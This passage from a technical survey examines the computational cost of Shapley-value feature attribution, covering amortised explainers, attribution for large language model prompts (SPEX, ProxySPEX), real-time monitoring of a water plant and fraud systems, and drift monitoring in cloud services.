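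Training takes most of the computation, and FastSHAP trains two networks in turn. *LightningSHAP* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2026) trains a single network instead. It calculates a coalition's value from the sum of its members' attributions, so it needs no separate surrogate. The sum captures little of the interaction between features, but the method reduced the total time for training and explanation by 25–60% on medium and large tabular datasets. Nearly all of the reduction was in training time. On the two smallest datasets, with fewer than 900 training rows, training took about 50% longer than FastSHAP's.

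LightningSHAP had lower error than FastSHAP on all ten tabular datasets. Both were much further from the reference attributions than a long sampling run was.

| Dataset | Permutation sampling | FastSHAP | LightningSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census (12 features) | 0.004 | 0.087 | 0.048 |
| Credit (23) | 0.003 | 0.083 | 0.033 |
| Jannis (55) | 0.012 | 0.178 | 0.145 |

Across the ten datasets, LightningSHAP's error was 11 to 37 times that of permutation sampling. Part of the gap may come from a difference in value functions. Where exact values were infeasible to compute, the reference attributions were based on marginal expectations, while the networks learn conditional expectations.

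### When does training pay off?

Let $C$ be the time to train the explainer, $c_s$ the time to explain one prediction by sampling, and $c_e$ the time for one pass through the explainer. For $N$ predictions, the explainer takes less time in total if $C + Nc_e < Nc_s$, that is, if

$$N > \frac{C}{c_s - c_e}.$$

Suppose training takes 30 minutes, about what Napolitano and Cagliero measured for FastSHAP on the census data. Also suppose that one pass takes a millisecond and that sampling evaluates 500 coalitions per prediction.

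| How the user samples | Time per prediction | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|
| 100 background rows, 1 ms per call | 50 seconds | 36 predictions |
| One baseline, 1 ms per call | 0.5 seconds | 3,600 predictions |
| One baseline, calls in large batches at 0.01 ms each | 5 ms | 450,000 predictions |

The time per call and the number of background rows therefore matter as much as the training time. Based on the measured times in Jethani and colleagues' image experiments, the break-even point was at most about 250 images for the dataset that took two and a half hours of training and 1,510 for the one that took nearly twelve.

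Training an explainer rarely makes sense for tree ensembles. Quadrature-TreeSHAP explained each prediction of a 1,000-tree census model in 1.3 milliseconds. An explainer that takes one millisecond would have to explain nearly six million predictions before the time it saved made up for 30 minutes of training, and its attributions would be less accurate.

The formula also assumes that both methods are accurate enough for the purpose. If the user needs smaller errors than the explainer can achieve, the explainer is unsuitable however many predictions need explaining.

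### Objections to amortised explainers

The main objection to a trained explainer is that nobody can tell how wrong a particular explanation is. Jethani and colleagues prove that the loss is smallest when the network outputs the exact Shapley values, but reaching that minimum requires unlimited data, perfect training and a sufficiently flexible network. Sampling gives a standard error with each attribution, but a trained explainer gives the same answer every time, so rerunning it doesn't reveal its error. Chen and colleagues point out that retraining the explainer can give different attributions. Comparing several trained explainers shows part of the error, but not any error they share.

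A user can measure the explainer's typical error by explaining a few hundred predictions again with a long sampling run and comparing the results. This checks the explainer's accuracy on average but not for any one prediction.

For an important prediction, the user could start from the explainer's output and improve it by sampling. One way is to treat the output as an additive surrogate for the value function and sample only the remainder, as RegressionMSR does. This helps maximum sample reuse, whose noise depends on the size of the coalition values. It doesn't help permutation sampling, because each feature adds the same amount to an additive surrogate in every order, so subtracting the surrogate and adding it back leaves the estimate unchanged. The same cancellation occurs in KernelSHAP's regression.

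Another way is to average the explainer's output with the sampling estimate, giving more weight to whichever has the smaller expected error. If the explainer's errors have a typical size of $a$ and average out to zero across predictions, and a feature's contributions have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ across orders, the explainer's output is as accurate as an estimate from $\sigma^2/a^2$ sampled orders. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $a = 0.02$, that is 25 orders. Adding the explainer's output to a 25-order run therefore gives the accuracy of 50 orders, but it saves only 25 of the 384 orders needed for a margin of 0.01. The FastSHAP measurements suggest a similar scale, since 1,000 evaluations are about 77 orders with 12 features and only 10 with 96. An explainer therefore helps much more with quick estimates than with precise ones.

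A second difficulty is that the explainer describes only the model it was trained on. When developers update the model, they have to retrain the explainer, and each version has to explain enough predictions to reach the break-even point. Napolitano and Cagliero tested this with an intrusion detector that they retrained every day for a week, along with its explainer. LightningSHAP reduced the cumulative time by up to 70% compared with FastSHAP, but it still had to be retrained with each update. TreeSHAP needs no retraining because it computes the attributions directly from the new trees.

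Unfamiliar inputs are the hardest case. FastSHAP's theoretical guarantee covers only inputs from the training distribution, and the network can explain rare inputs badly with almost no increase in its average loss. This problem matters most in anomaly detection.

A user can run the explainer on ordinary inputs and use sampling for unusual ones. If sampling takes 50 seconds per prediction, using it for 1% of 10,000 predictions brings the total to about 84 minutes, compared with nearly six days for sampling all of them. However, the user needs a reliable way to recognise unusual inputs, and sampling can't correct the coalition values of a surrogate that was trained on few similar inputs.

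## What does it cost when the model is a large language model?

When Shapley attribution is applied to a large language model (LLM), the features are pieces of the prompt. The number of model calls depends mainly on how finely the user divides the prompt. At 100 evaluations per feature, attributing an answer to a prompt's 1,000 tokens takes 100,000 model calls, while attributing it to the prompt's 20 sentences takes 2,000. Neither needs background data, because the user can delete or blank out text instead of drawing replacements from a dataset.

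### Choosing the features

Tokens are the units an LLM reads, usually words or parts of words. *TokenSHAP* (2024), an early method for LLMs, uses Monte Carlo sampling to estimate Shapley values for tokens or longer strings. The features can also be words, sentences, or whole documents in a system that retrieves sources before answering. Five retrieved documents form only 32 coalitions, so computing exact values takes 32 calls to the model.

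Hiding very small features can produce misleading inputs. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains LLMs that read table rows as text, hides each field as a whole. Hiding only the "5" in "Age: 50" would leave "Age: 0", a false age instead of no age.

The choice of features also changes the attributions. Suppose an answer depends on three words all being present, two of them in the same sentence. If the features are words, each of the three gets a third of the credit. If the features are sentences, the sentence with two of the words gets half the credit, although those two words together got two thirds.

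### Hiding text without a dataset

The user can delete the text of a feature that is absent from the coalition, replace it with a placeholder token, or replace it with something neutral such as "not recorded". Each option works like a single baseline, so evaluating a coalition takes one model call. But the attributions depend on which option is used, and the model may respond to the edited prompt being unusual as well as to the missing information.

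Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, give the example of a film review that says "Her acting never fails to impress". Deleting "never" leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, while replacing it with a placeholder leaves a visible gap. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) argues that a mask token removes a word's meaning without creating an unnatural input. That is plausible for models trained to fill in masked words, but most text generators were trained to predict the next token, on text that rarely contains such gaps.

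The measured effect of the replacement varies between settings. *OmniTrace* (2026) tested two ways of hiding a random text passage from models that read text and images. Replacing every token with the same average embedding (the vector that represents a token inside the model) lowered the log-probability of the response by 1.70 per token, whichever passage was hidden. This cuts a typical token's probability to less than a fifth of its original value. Using blank tokens instead lowered the log-probability by only 0.03 per token. For video and audio, the two replacements gave similar results.

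*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) used an LLM to simulate survey respondents and hid the three most influential facts about each person. Deleting these facts changed 52.9% of the answers, and replacing them with "not recorded" changed 54.3%, although the two methods may have changed different answers.

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) treats a hidden token as one that could have been any token in the vocabulary, which avoids having to choose a replacement. This is similar to the averaging over data in earlier sections, except that the language model supplies the distribution. In a Shapley calculation, averaging over sampled replacements would multiply the number of model calls, just as averaging over background rows does.

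### What one explanation costs

The table assumes a 1,000-token prompt and 100 evaluations per feature, roughly the budget in the benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues. Their largest problem had 101 features, so it is uncertain how accurate the estimates would be with this budget for 1,000 tokens. Prices vary between models, so the table uses a round figure of $1 per million tokens read. It also assumes one second per call.

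| Features | Calls | Tokens read | Price | Time, one call at a time | Time, 50 calls at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 100,000 | 100 million | $100 | 28 hours | 33 minutes |
| 20 sentences | 2,000 | 2 million | $2 | 33 minutes | 40 seconds |
| 5 documents, exact | 32 | 32,000 | $0.03 | 32 seconds | 1 second |

Processing the prompt once costs a tenth of a cent, so the token-level explanation costs 100,000 times as much. When each token is a feature, a longer prompt requires more calls and more text per call, so the cost grows with the square of the prompt's length. Explaining a 10,000-token prompt would cost $10,000. Deleting absent text instead of masking it roughly halves these costs, because the average coalition contains half of the features.

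Caching can reduce the price further. A server can store its work on the beginning of one prompt and reuse it for another that starts the same way, so fixed instructions should come before the text that varies. Within the varying text, the saving depends on the number of features. If each sentence is present half the time, a complete cache would avoid about half of the input processing for 2,000 versions of a 20-sentence prompt. With 1,000 tokens as features, even among 100,000 versions, each typically shares only about its first 17 tokens with another, so caching saves almost nothing.

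Batching mainly saves time. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) ran an LLM with 8 billion parameters on one H100 GPU in batches of 50. Testing it on 120 multiple-choice questions took about 1.7 seconds, or 14 milliseconds per question. At that rate, 100,000 prompts of similar length would take about 24 minutes. Some providers also charge less for requests that can wait. At half price, the $100 explanation would cost $50.

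### Turning an answer into a number

A value function has to return a number, but an LLM returns text, so the user has to decide what to measure before attributing anything.

One option is to fix the original answer and measure its log-probability given each edited prompt. The attributions add up to the difference between the answer's log-probability with the full prompt and with everything hidden. The model generates no new text, so the result doesn't depend on random generation. For a true-or-false question, Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False". These measures require access to token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. They can also penalise a change of wording. If an edited prompt leads the model to write "It's Paris" instead of "Paris", the original answer becomes less likely although the content is the same.

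The other option is to let the model write a new answer to each edited prompt, then score that answer's content. In *llmSHAP*, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) measured the similarity between each new answer's embedding and the original answer's embedding. This works without token probabilities, but a similarity score may miss a small change that matters, such as an added "not".

The price rises if the model also has to write answers. Suppose the provider charges $5 per million tokens written. For the 20-sentence prompt, 2,000 answers of 200 tokens would add $2, doubling the price. If the model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning before each answer, the reasoning adds another $50.

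### Noise from random generation

LLMs usually choose each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Answering the persona, not the person* found that about 29.5% of answer pairs from identical calls differed.

This randomness can break efficiency, the property that the attributions add up to the total change in output. Each coalition value appears with a plus sign in some marginal contributions and a minus sign in others. If the model generates a new answer each time, these terms no longer cancel. Naudot and colleagues restore efficiency by storing one answer per coalition and reusing it. With ten features, this also cuts the exact calculation from 10,240 calls to 1,024. But they warn that reusing answers hides the randomness from the user. Repeating the calculation with new answers could give different attributions that also add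 up correctly.

Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but multiplies the calls. Under permutation sampling, new feature orders are a better use of those calls. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of a feature's contribution across orders, $\tau$ the standard deviation of the score across repeated answers, and $r$ the number of answers per coalition. With $K$ orders, the variance of the estimate is

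$$\frac{\sigma^2 + 2\tau^2/r}{K}.$$

For a fixed number of calls, $K$ is proportional to $1/r$, so the variance is lowest at $r = 1$. If $\sigma$ and $\tau$ are both 0.1, random generation triples the number of orders needed.

When the user evaluates every coalition, generating repeated answers reduces noise most for a few of them. With ten features, about 86% of the noise variance in a feature's attribution comes from four coalitions: the empty one, the full one, the feature alone, and all the features except that one. Across all ten features, there are 22 such coalitions. Generating ten answers instead of one for each of them takes 198 extra calls and more than halves the noise.

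Naudot and colleagues tested approximations that need fewer model calls on medical prompts with 4 to 10 symptoms. One approximation computes Shapley values within a sliding window of three neighbouring features and keeps the rest present. With ten features, it takes at most 64 calls instead of 1,024. It came closer to the full calculation than removing one feature at a time did, but it violates the Shapley axioms of efficiency and symmetry. In their four-feature counterexample, the attributions add up to 1.25 instead of 2.

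### SPEX and ProxySPEX

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX for long inputs in which only a few combinations of features matter. It starts from the Fourier transform of the value function, which rewrites it as a sum of terms:

$$v(S) = \sum_T (-1)^{|S \cap T|} F(T).$$

Each term belongs to a set of features $T$ and changes sign whenever one of them joins or leaves the coalition. There are $2^n$ terms, but SPEX assumes that nearly all are close to zero and that the large ones involve few features, usually fewer than five. Once it has found the large terms, the Shapley values follow without further model calls:

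$$\phi_i = -2\sum_{T \ni i,\; |T|\text{ odd}} \frac{F(T)}{|T|}.$$

For the product $x_2x_3$ in the worked example, $F(\{2\}) = -\tfrac14$, which gives feature 2 an attribution of 0.5 as before. The term for $\{2, 3\}$ does not contribute because that set has an even number of features.

SPEX finds the large terms by choosing coalitions that let it calculate the sums of many separate groups of terms. If a group contains only one large term, changing the coalitions in a planned way flips the sign of the group's sum in a pattern that identifies the term's features. SPEX decodes this pattern with an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering messages from noisy signals. It then subtracts the term and continues searching.

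The number of calls grows only with the logarithm of $n$. Kang and colleagues measured an explanation's accuracy by $R^2$, the share of variation in the model's output across random coalitions that the explanation predicts. They compared their method with LIME, which fits one term per feature.

| Task | Features | Calls | $R^2$, SPEX | $R^2$, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 256–511 words | 35,000–39,000 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
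| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 43,000 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| Questions about a passage | 512–1,023 words | 39,000–43,000 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | 28,000–31,000 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The film-review model was DistilBERT, a small text classifier. The question-answering tasks used a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, which is also small by current standards. At the price assumed above, 43,000 calls on a 1,000-token prompt would cost $43.

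KernelSHAP's $R^2$ was often negative, meaning that it predicted the outputs worse than their average would have, and fell to −17 for the longest reviews. This doesn't show how far its estimates were from the true Shapley values, because even exact Shapley values can predict the outputs of random coalitions badly. A high $R^2$ for SPEX also doesn't directly measure the accuracy of the Shapley values SPEX implies.

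Butler and colleagues found that when a combination of features matters, the smaller combinations within it usually matter too. On a sentiment task and an image-captioning task, removing one feature from a strong combination left one that was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. ProxySPEX also uses this pattern to reduce the number of calls. Boosted decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX evaluates random coalitions, fits trees to the results and extracts the Fourier terms from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy.

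On those two tasks, ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the calls, but total time fell only by factors of about three and five. The text experiments covered 64 to 512 features with budgets of $2n\log_2 n$ to $8n\log_2 n$ calls, or 9,200 to 37,000 calls for 512 words. ProxySPEX explained the outputs about 15–25% better than a sparse linear model, but its trees perform poorly when a large combination of features matters but its parts don't.

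*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, a successor to ProxySPEX that extracts interactions from the trees much faster and can correct the trees' errors by sampling. It had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 datasets and ran with more than 1,000 features. For ordinary attributions it works much like RegressionMSR, so most of the advance is in measuring interactions. The true values for its larger tests came from tree models, graph networks and synthetic functions, so these tests don't establish its accuracy on long prompts.

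### Using a coarse search or a cheaper model

A user can find the important passages first and score individual tokens only in those. In the 1,000-token example, scoring 20 sentences takes 2,000 calls. Scoring the 100 tokens in the two most important sentences takes another 10,000, for a total of $12 instead of $100. The token attributions then assume that the other sentences are always present, and words in those sentences get no attribution of their own.

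*Focus-LIME* (2026) uses a cheaper model to search for relevant passages and the target model to produce the final explanation. On contracts, with GPT-4o as the target model, it scored 0.481 on a test that removes the highest-ranked text, close to the 0.489 it scored when GPT-4o also did the search. Explanations from the cheaper model alone scored 0. In this test, the cheaper model could find the relevant passages but could not explain the target model's answer.

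*RoPE-LIME* (2026) explains a closed model's output without calling that model repeatedly. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) cautions that even when two open models agree on an internal signal, one model's signal may not predict the other's attributions.

*TokenShapley* (2025) does much of the work in advance by building a searchable store of examples. This helps only if the user explains enough answers to justify building the store, which may also expose private text.

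### Comparison with gradients

Gradient-based attribution measures how the probability of an answer responds to small changes in the token embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token and take about three times the computation of a forward pass alone. For the 1,000-token prompt, 100,000 calls would take about 33,000 times as much computation as this. Integrated gradients averages the gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, so 50 steps would take about as much computation as 150 forward passes.

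More elaborate methods are still fast. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which also uses second derivatives, took 1,230 seconds to explain 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, or 1.23 seconds each. Even at 10 milliseconds per call, a Shapley estimate with 100 evaluations per token would take 34 minutes for each input. But computing gradients requires access to the model's internals, which users who can only send prompts to a commercial service don't have.

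Gradients also measure the effect of a tiny change to a token's embedding rather than the effect of removing the token. Integrated gradients is closer to the Shapley value in principle, but *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) finds that it performs poorly on LLMs because its path passes through embeddings that don't resemble real text. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adds that noise can build up over the generated tokens in long answers.

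The available evidence on agreement is indirect. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four benchmarks that found median rank correlations below 0.5. The comparison did not include LLMs, and some of the disagreement is unsurprising because the methods measure different things. Someone with access to the model can test agreement directly on a few ten-sentence prompts by comparing exact Shapley values, which take 1,024 calls per prompt, with gradient scores summed over each sentence.

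## When is the cost too high for monitoring?

Shapley attribution takes too much computation for monitoring when a system needs explanations faster than its hardware can make the necessary model calls. With a slow black-box model, the hardware usually can't explain every input as it arrives, but it can often keep up if the system explains only the alarms, or a sample of inputs each night.

### A test for feasibility

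Suppose each explanation takes $c$ model calls, the system needs $\lambda$ explanations per second, and the hardware can make $R$ calls per second. The hardware keeps up only if

$$c\,\lambda \le R.$$

Otherwise unexplained inputs pile up, and the delay grows for as long as the system runs.

The rate $\lambda$ depends on what the explanations are for. An operator may want every input explained, only the inputs that raise an alarm, or a batch of inputs whose attributions show whether the model's behaviour is changing. The table assumes ten inputs arrive per second and each explanation uses 500 coalitions and 100 background rows, or about 50,000 model calls.

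| Job | Explanations | Average calls per second |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 10 per second | 500,000 |
| Alarms only, for one input in 10,000 | 86 per day | 50 |
| A nightly batch of 500 inputs | 500 per day | 289 |

At one millisecond per call, a single machine makes 1,000 calls per second. That is enough for the alarms or the nightly batch, but explaining every input would take 500 machines. Even if large batches raised each machine's speed to 100,000 calls per second, explaining every input would still take five machines.

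An explanation also has to arrive in time to be useful, so a deadline of $D$ seconds requires $c/R \le D$. One machine at 1,000 calls per second takes 50 seconds per explanation, which is acceptable for an engineer investigating a fault but too slow for a payment that must go through immediately. Splitting the coalitions among several machines shortens the wait.

An average alarm rate can hide bursts. A ten-minute incident that raises an alarm every second produces 600 alarms, and explaining them all on one machine would take more than eight hours. The machine could keep up if it explained only one alarm per minute, which may be enough because consecutive alarms from the same incident often have similar causes.

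### A water-treatment plant with a one-second limit

*ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) provides the most detailed measurements. It uses data from Secure Water Treatment, a scaled-down but fully working plant for security research. The plant's 44 active sensors and actuators produce readings once per second. These readings become 69 features once categories, such as valve positions, are coded as yes-or-no values. A recurrent neural network takes a ten-second window of data and outputs the probability of an attack. The researchers set a limit of one second for explaining each window because new readings arrive every second.

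KernelSHAP treats every feature at every second as a separate input, so each window has 690 inputs. Its default budget is $2 \times 690 + 2{,}048 = 3{,}428$ coalitions. With the study's 500 background rows, one explanation requires about 1.7 million network evaluations. At one millisecond each, they would take 29 minutes, so meeting the limit requires hardware about 1,700 times faster.

ShaTS, the researchers' own method, groups the features before it computes attributions. It can group them by sensor, so that all ten seconds of readings from one sensor join or leave a coalition together, which reduces the number of players from 690 to 44. It can also group readings by second or by the plant's six treatment processes.

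The timing tests used a workstation with 16 GB of graphics memory, 500 to 8,000 coalitions and 10 to 320 background rows. KernelSHAP exceeded one second in more of these settings than ShaTS did. It also often ran out of graphics memory and had to use the slower main memory. With 8,000 coalitions and 320 rows, it ran out of main memory too and could not finish. That setting requires 2.56 million inputs of 690 numbers each, or about 14 GB at eight bytes per number. Processing them in smaller portions would reduce the memory needed but not the number of model runs.

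ShaTS stayed within the graphics memory throughout and met the one-second time limit in most settings. However, its accuracy tests used 500 background rows, more than any of the timing tests, so the results don't show that the settings behind the reported accuracy meet the limit.

Another test varied the window from 2 to 60 seconds, with 2,000 coalitions and 40 background rows. KernelSHAP soon exceeded the limit as the windows grew, while the time for ShaTS stayed nearly flat because there were always 44 groups. A 30-second window has 2,070 inputs, so 2,000 coalitions are too few for a regression to determine all the attributions. Using enough coalitions for the longer windows would have made KernelSHAP even slower.

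Having fewer players may not fully explain the difference in speed. The ShaTS budget applies to each group separately, so the 880 coalitions per sensor in the accuracy tests could add up to far more than KernelSHAP's 3,428. The software also differed, since KernelSHAP ran the network on the graphics processor but did its own calculations elsewhere.

Grouping helped find the source of an attack. The network detected 21 of the 28 attacks in the test data. For each detected attack, the researchers averaged the attributions over the whole attack and checked whether the top-ranked component had been attacked. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that ShaTS was right in 14 cases, compared with 6 for KernelSHAP with its attributions summed by sensor. For the treatment process, the figures were 19 and 8. In an attack on one chemical sensor, ShaTS gave that sensor 91.7% of the credit, while KernelSHAP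 gave it 17.8% and ranked another sensor first with 17.9%.

Such a close result suggests that sampling noise explains part of the gap. KernelSHAP used only about five coalitions per input, which is very few compared with the benchmarks described earlier. A larger budget might have improved its ranking, but it would also have taken longer.

A concentrated attribution can also miss the component that was attacked. When attackers targeted one pump and a tank sensor, ShaTS assigned 88% of the credit to a different pump. This could still describe the network correctly, because the network may have reacted to a side effect of the attack. The score measures how useful the attributions are for locating attacks, and is a weaker measure of how close they are to the true Shapley values. The researchers tested their own method on one dataset with one type of network, so results could differ at other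 plants.

The six-process grouping is the easiest to justify computationally. It has only 64 coalitions, so exact attributions with 500 background rows take about 31,500 model inputs, or a third of a second at 100,000 inputs per second. KernelSHAP's default takes 54 times as many inputs. The operator learns which part of the plant to inspect but not which sensor, and could run a slower analysis of that part afterwards.

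### Payments and data streams

Fraud detection has tighter limits. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a system that has 200 milliseconds for the whole decision. If each model call took one millisecond, spending all of that time on the explanation would allow 200 calls. That is enough for only two coalitions with 100 background rows each, or nine feature orders with a single baseline and 20 features.

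*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied risk systems with time limits of a few milliseconds. It used amortised explainers, which output attributions in one pass, to meet these limits. It excluded causal versions of the Shapley value and versions that use generative models to keep inputs realistic, because the extra models and assumptions are often incompatible with such short time limits. A time limit can therefore also restrict which value function is practical.

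Their study also compared eight versions of the Shapley value in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. None of the versions improved the analysts' performance, but explanations made them more confident in their decisions. This suggests testing whether explanations help analysts before paying to compute them. If they do help, a company may still not need them in real time, since it could block a suspicious payment immediately and compute the explanation when an analyst opens the case.

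Long computations can be practical when data arrive slowly. Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking*, timed SHAP on adaptive random forests, which are tree ensembles that keep learning as data arrive. Explaining 1,000 electricity-market records took 61 seconds with three features, 1,414 seconds with seven and 2,982 seconds with all eight. Adding the eighth feature roughly doubled the time, as we would expect from going through every combination of features.

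That is still only about three seconds per record, and by their description, the market data arrive every five minutes. One computer could compute an explanation for every record and be idle 99% of the time. The same computation would be far too slow for a mobile base station that makes many decisions per second.

DAFI, a method for networks, runs SHAP only when the inputs change. It compares each feature's distribution in consecutive training batches and uses SHAP if the total difference passes a threshold. Otherwise, it uses a much faster measure that adds up how well the splits on each feature separate the classes. On mobile-network data, this reduced the running time from 1,488 to 674 seconds.

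DAFI saves time, but its choice of when to run SHAP may add little. DAFI's ranking of the most important features matched SHAP's exactly in 40% of cases, compared with 9% for the fast measure alone. DAFI took 45% as long as SHAP, so it probably used SHAP for roughly 45% of the explanations, and those match automatically. Running SHAP on the same share of cases, chosen at random, would have given about 50% agreement. On the other two datasets, the same rough calculation also gives higher agreement than DAFI achieved.

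If the model is a tree ensemble with fixed outputs at its leaves, TreeSHAP usually removes the need for such compromises. It took 1.3 milliseconds per prediction in the earlier measurement of a 1,000-tree model, so explaining ten inputs per second would use about 1% of the available time. *XION* (2026), a study of network-traffic anomalies, ran TreeSHAP as a separate step, only after a tree-based detector had raised an alert.

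### Exact formulas for sliding windows

Some live quantities have such a simple form that their Shapley values take almost no computation. *Closed-Form Predicate-Level Shapley Attribution for Sliding-Window Aggregates* (Khani and Assent, 2026) explains averages, variances, sums and counts over the most recent records in a stream. The players are the records instead of a model's features. A company could use this to find out which region's requests raised the average response time of its website.

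For an average, we can derive the formula by adding the records in random order. Let record $i$ have the value $y_i$, and let $\bar y_{-i}$ be the average of the other $N-1$ records. If record $i$ comes first, it raises the average from zero, the value assigned to an empty window, to $y_i$. If it comes in position $k$ after that, it changes the average by $(y_i - \bar y_{-i})/k$ in expectation. All positions are equally likely, so

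$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\Bigl[y_i + (H_N - 1)(y_i - \bar y_{-i})\Bigr], \qquad H_N = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1N.$$

For the values 2, 4 and 10, the attributions are −0.72, 0.78 and 5.28, which add up to the average of 5.33.

We get the attribution of a group, such as all requests from one region, by adding up this formula over its members. The result depends only on the number of records and the sum of their values, for the group and for the whole window, so the program only has to update these totals when a record enters or leaves. Computing variances also requires the sums of squares.

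Each update with the formulas took about 2 microseconds, even with a million records in the window, while permutation sampling with 100 orders took 576 milliseconds for 10,000 records. A companion paper, *Incremental Delta-Shapley* (Khani and Assent, 2026), describes a monitoring program built on the formulas. A query took 1.3 microseconds, while sampling 200 orders took about 1.8 seconds and still left an error of about 11%.

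One example used a month of New York taxi trips. Early one morning, the average fare over the previous hour reached \$44.29. Of the 289 trips, 128 started at airports and contributed \$63.44 to the average, while 136 from Manhattan contributed −\$35.73. The other 25 trips contributed the rest.

Attributions for maximums, minimums and percentiles can't be computed from the count, sum and sum of squares alone. The records {1, 5, 6} and {2, 3, 7} have the same three totals, but their maximums are 6 and 7, so no formula based on those totals could give attributions that add up to the correct maximum for both. Khani and Assent also exclude the predictions of machine-learning models from their program, so their results don't reduce the computation needed to explain a neural network, even one that takes the same stream as input.

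### Tracking attributions over batches

A batch of attributions can show how a model's behaviour is changing before anyone knows whether its predictions were correct. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares the attributions of predictions on training data with those on new data, and calls a difference between them an explanation shift.

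Attributions can be more informative than the inputs because they reflect how the model uses its features. If a feature that the model ignores starts to drift, its baseline and marginal attributions stay at zero, so it raises no false alarm. Attributions can also reveal changes that are missed when each feature is monitored separately. In the product $x_2x_3$ from the worked example, suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. With an all-zero baseline, each has an average attribution of 0.125 if the two are independent and 0.25 if they are always equal. If the features went from independent to always equal, both attributions would double, but neither feature's own distribution would change.

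The average prediction would also double in this example, so a simpler monitor of the model's outputs would detect a change too. The attributions would show which features were involved. Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shifts were more sensitive indicators of changes in model behaviour than methods based on distribution shifts.

Attributions depend only on the model, the explained inputs and the background data. If the relationship between inputs and true outcomes changes while the inputs stay the same, the attributions don't change, however inaccurate the predictions become. For example, if applicants with the same incomes and debts began to default more often, a credit model's attributions wouldn't change, and detecting the problem would require data on outcomes.

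Averages can also hide changes. If a feature adds 0.3 to half the predictions and subtracts 0.3 from the other half, its average attribution is zero, the same as for an unused feature. Comparing whole distributions avoids this. *FMMO* (2026) uses TreeSHAP to monitor tree models but adds a second, simpler model of their overall behaviour. It does so because combining individual explanations can miss interactions and dependence between features across the population.

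### Why batches need few calls per input

Monitoring an average takes far less computation than explaining each input accurately. Suppose we explain $M$ inputs using $K$ independent feature orders for each, with one background row per order. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of a feature's true attributions across inputs and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of its contributions for a single input. The variance of the estimated average is

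$$\frac{s^2 + \sigma^2/K}{M}.$$

For a fixed number of model calls, the number of inputs $M$ is proportional to $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of orders per input, so the variance is lowest with one order per input. With 50 features and $s = \sigma = 0.1$, one order for each of 10,000 inputs takes 510,000 calls and gives a standard error of 0.0014. Running 384 orders on each of 26 inputs takes about as many calls but gives a standard error of 0.02. At one millisecond per call, either takes less than nine minutes.

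Averaging over many inputs reduces sampling noise in signed attributions, but not in every summary. AWS's *Create a SHAP Baseline for Models in Production* lists the mean absolute value, the median and the mean square as ways to combine attributions over many inputs. Sampling noise raises the mean absolute value because positive and negative errors don't cancel once their signs are removed. A feature whose true attribution is always zero, but whose estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1, would get a mean absolute attribution of about 0.08. If the operator later used more orders per input, this figure would fall, which could look like a change in the model. Using the same number of orders for every batch reduces this risk, but a change in the noise could still look like drift.

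### What cloud services monitor

Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes a preview version that tracks changes in SHAP values, either on demand or on a schedule. A company could learn from an alert, for example, that an important feature has suddenly lost its influence. The monitoring is free during the preview, but customers still pay for the predictions and explanations it requires. In the older version, they can reduce costs by monitoring only a sample of requests.

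Google estimates attributions for tabular data by sampling. By default, Google Cloud runs the batch of explanations for a custom model on n1-standard-2, a machine type with only two virtual processors. A machine that small suits a scheduled job that isn't urgent.

Google Cloud's *Monitor feature attribution skew and drift* says that comparing live attributions with those on the training data requires the original training dataset, while comparing them with earlier live attributions doesn't. A company that bought its model without the training data could therefore still monitor changes over time, though it would need a baseline or background data to compute each attribution.

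AWS uses a specific score for the comparison. AWS's *Feature attribution drift for models in production* ranks the features by their live attributions, then computes

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{a_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

where $a_i$ is the training-data attribution of the feature now in position $i$. Dividing this by its value for the original ranking gives a score called NDCG, which equals 1 if the ranking hasn't changed. AWS raises an alert when it falls below 0.90.

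In AWS's example, a college-admissions model has training attributions of 0.70 for test scores, 0.50 for grades and 0.05 for class rank. If the live ranking is the exact reverse, the score is 0.69, which triggers an alert. If only the top two features swap, the score is 0.93, which doesn't trigger one. The score also stays at 1 if all three attributions become nearly equal without changing order. To detect such changes, an operator needs to compare the attributions themselves.

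AWS closed its monitoring service, SageMaker Model Monitor, to new customers on 30 July 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, but AWS plans no new features, according to *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change*.

### When the background data go out of date

If the inputs drift while the background stays fixed, marginal attributions increasingly explain how current inputs differ from past ones. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* gives the example of fraud, where criminals change their methods to avoid detection and so invalidate old records of feature importance.

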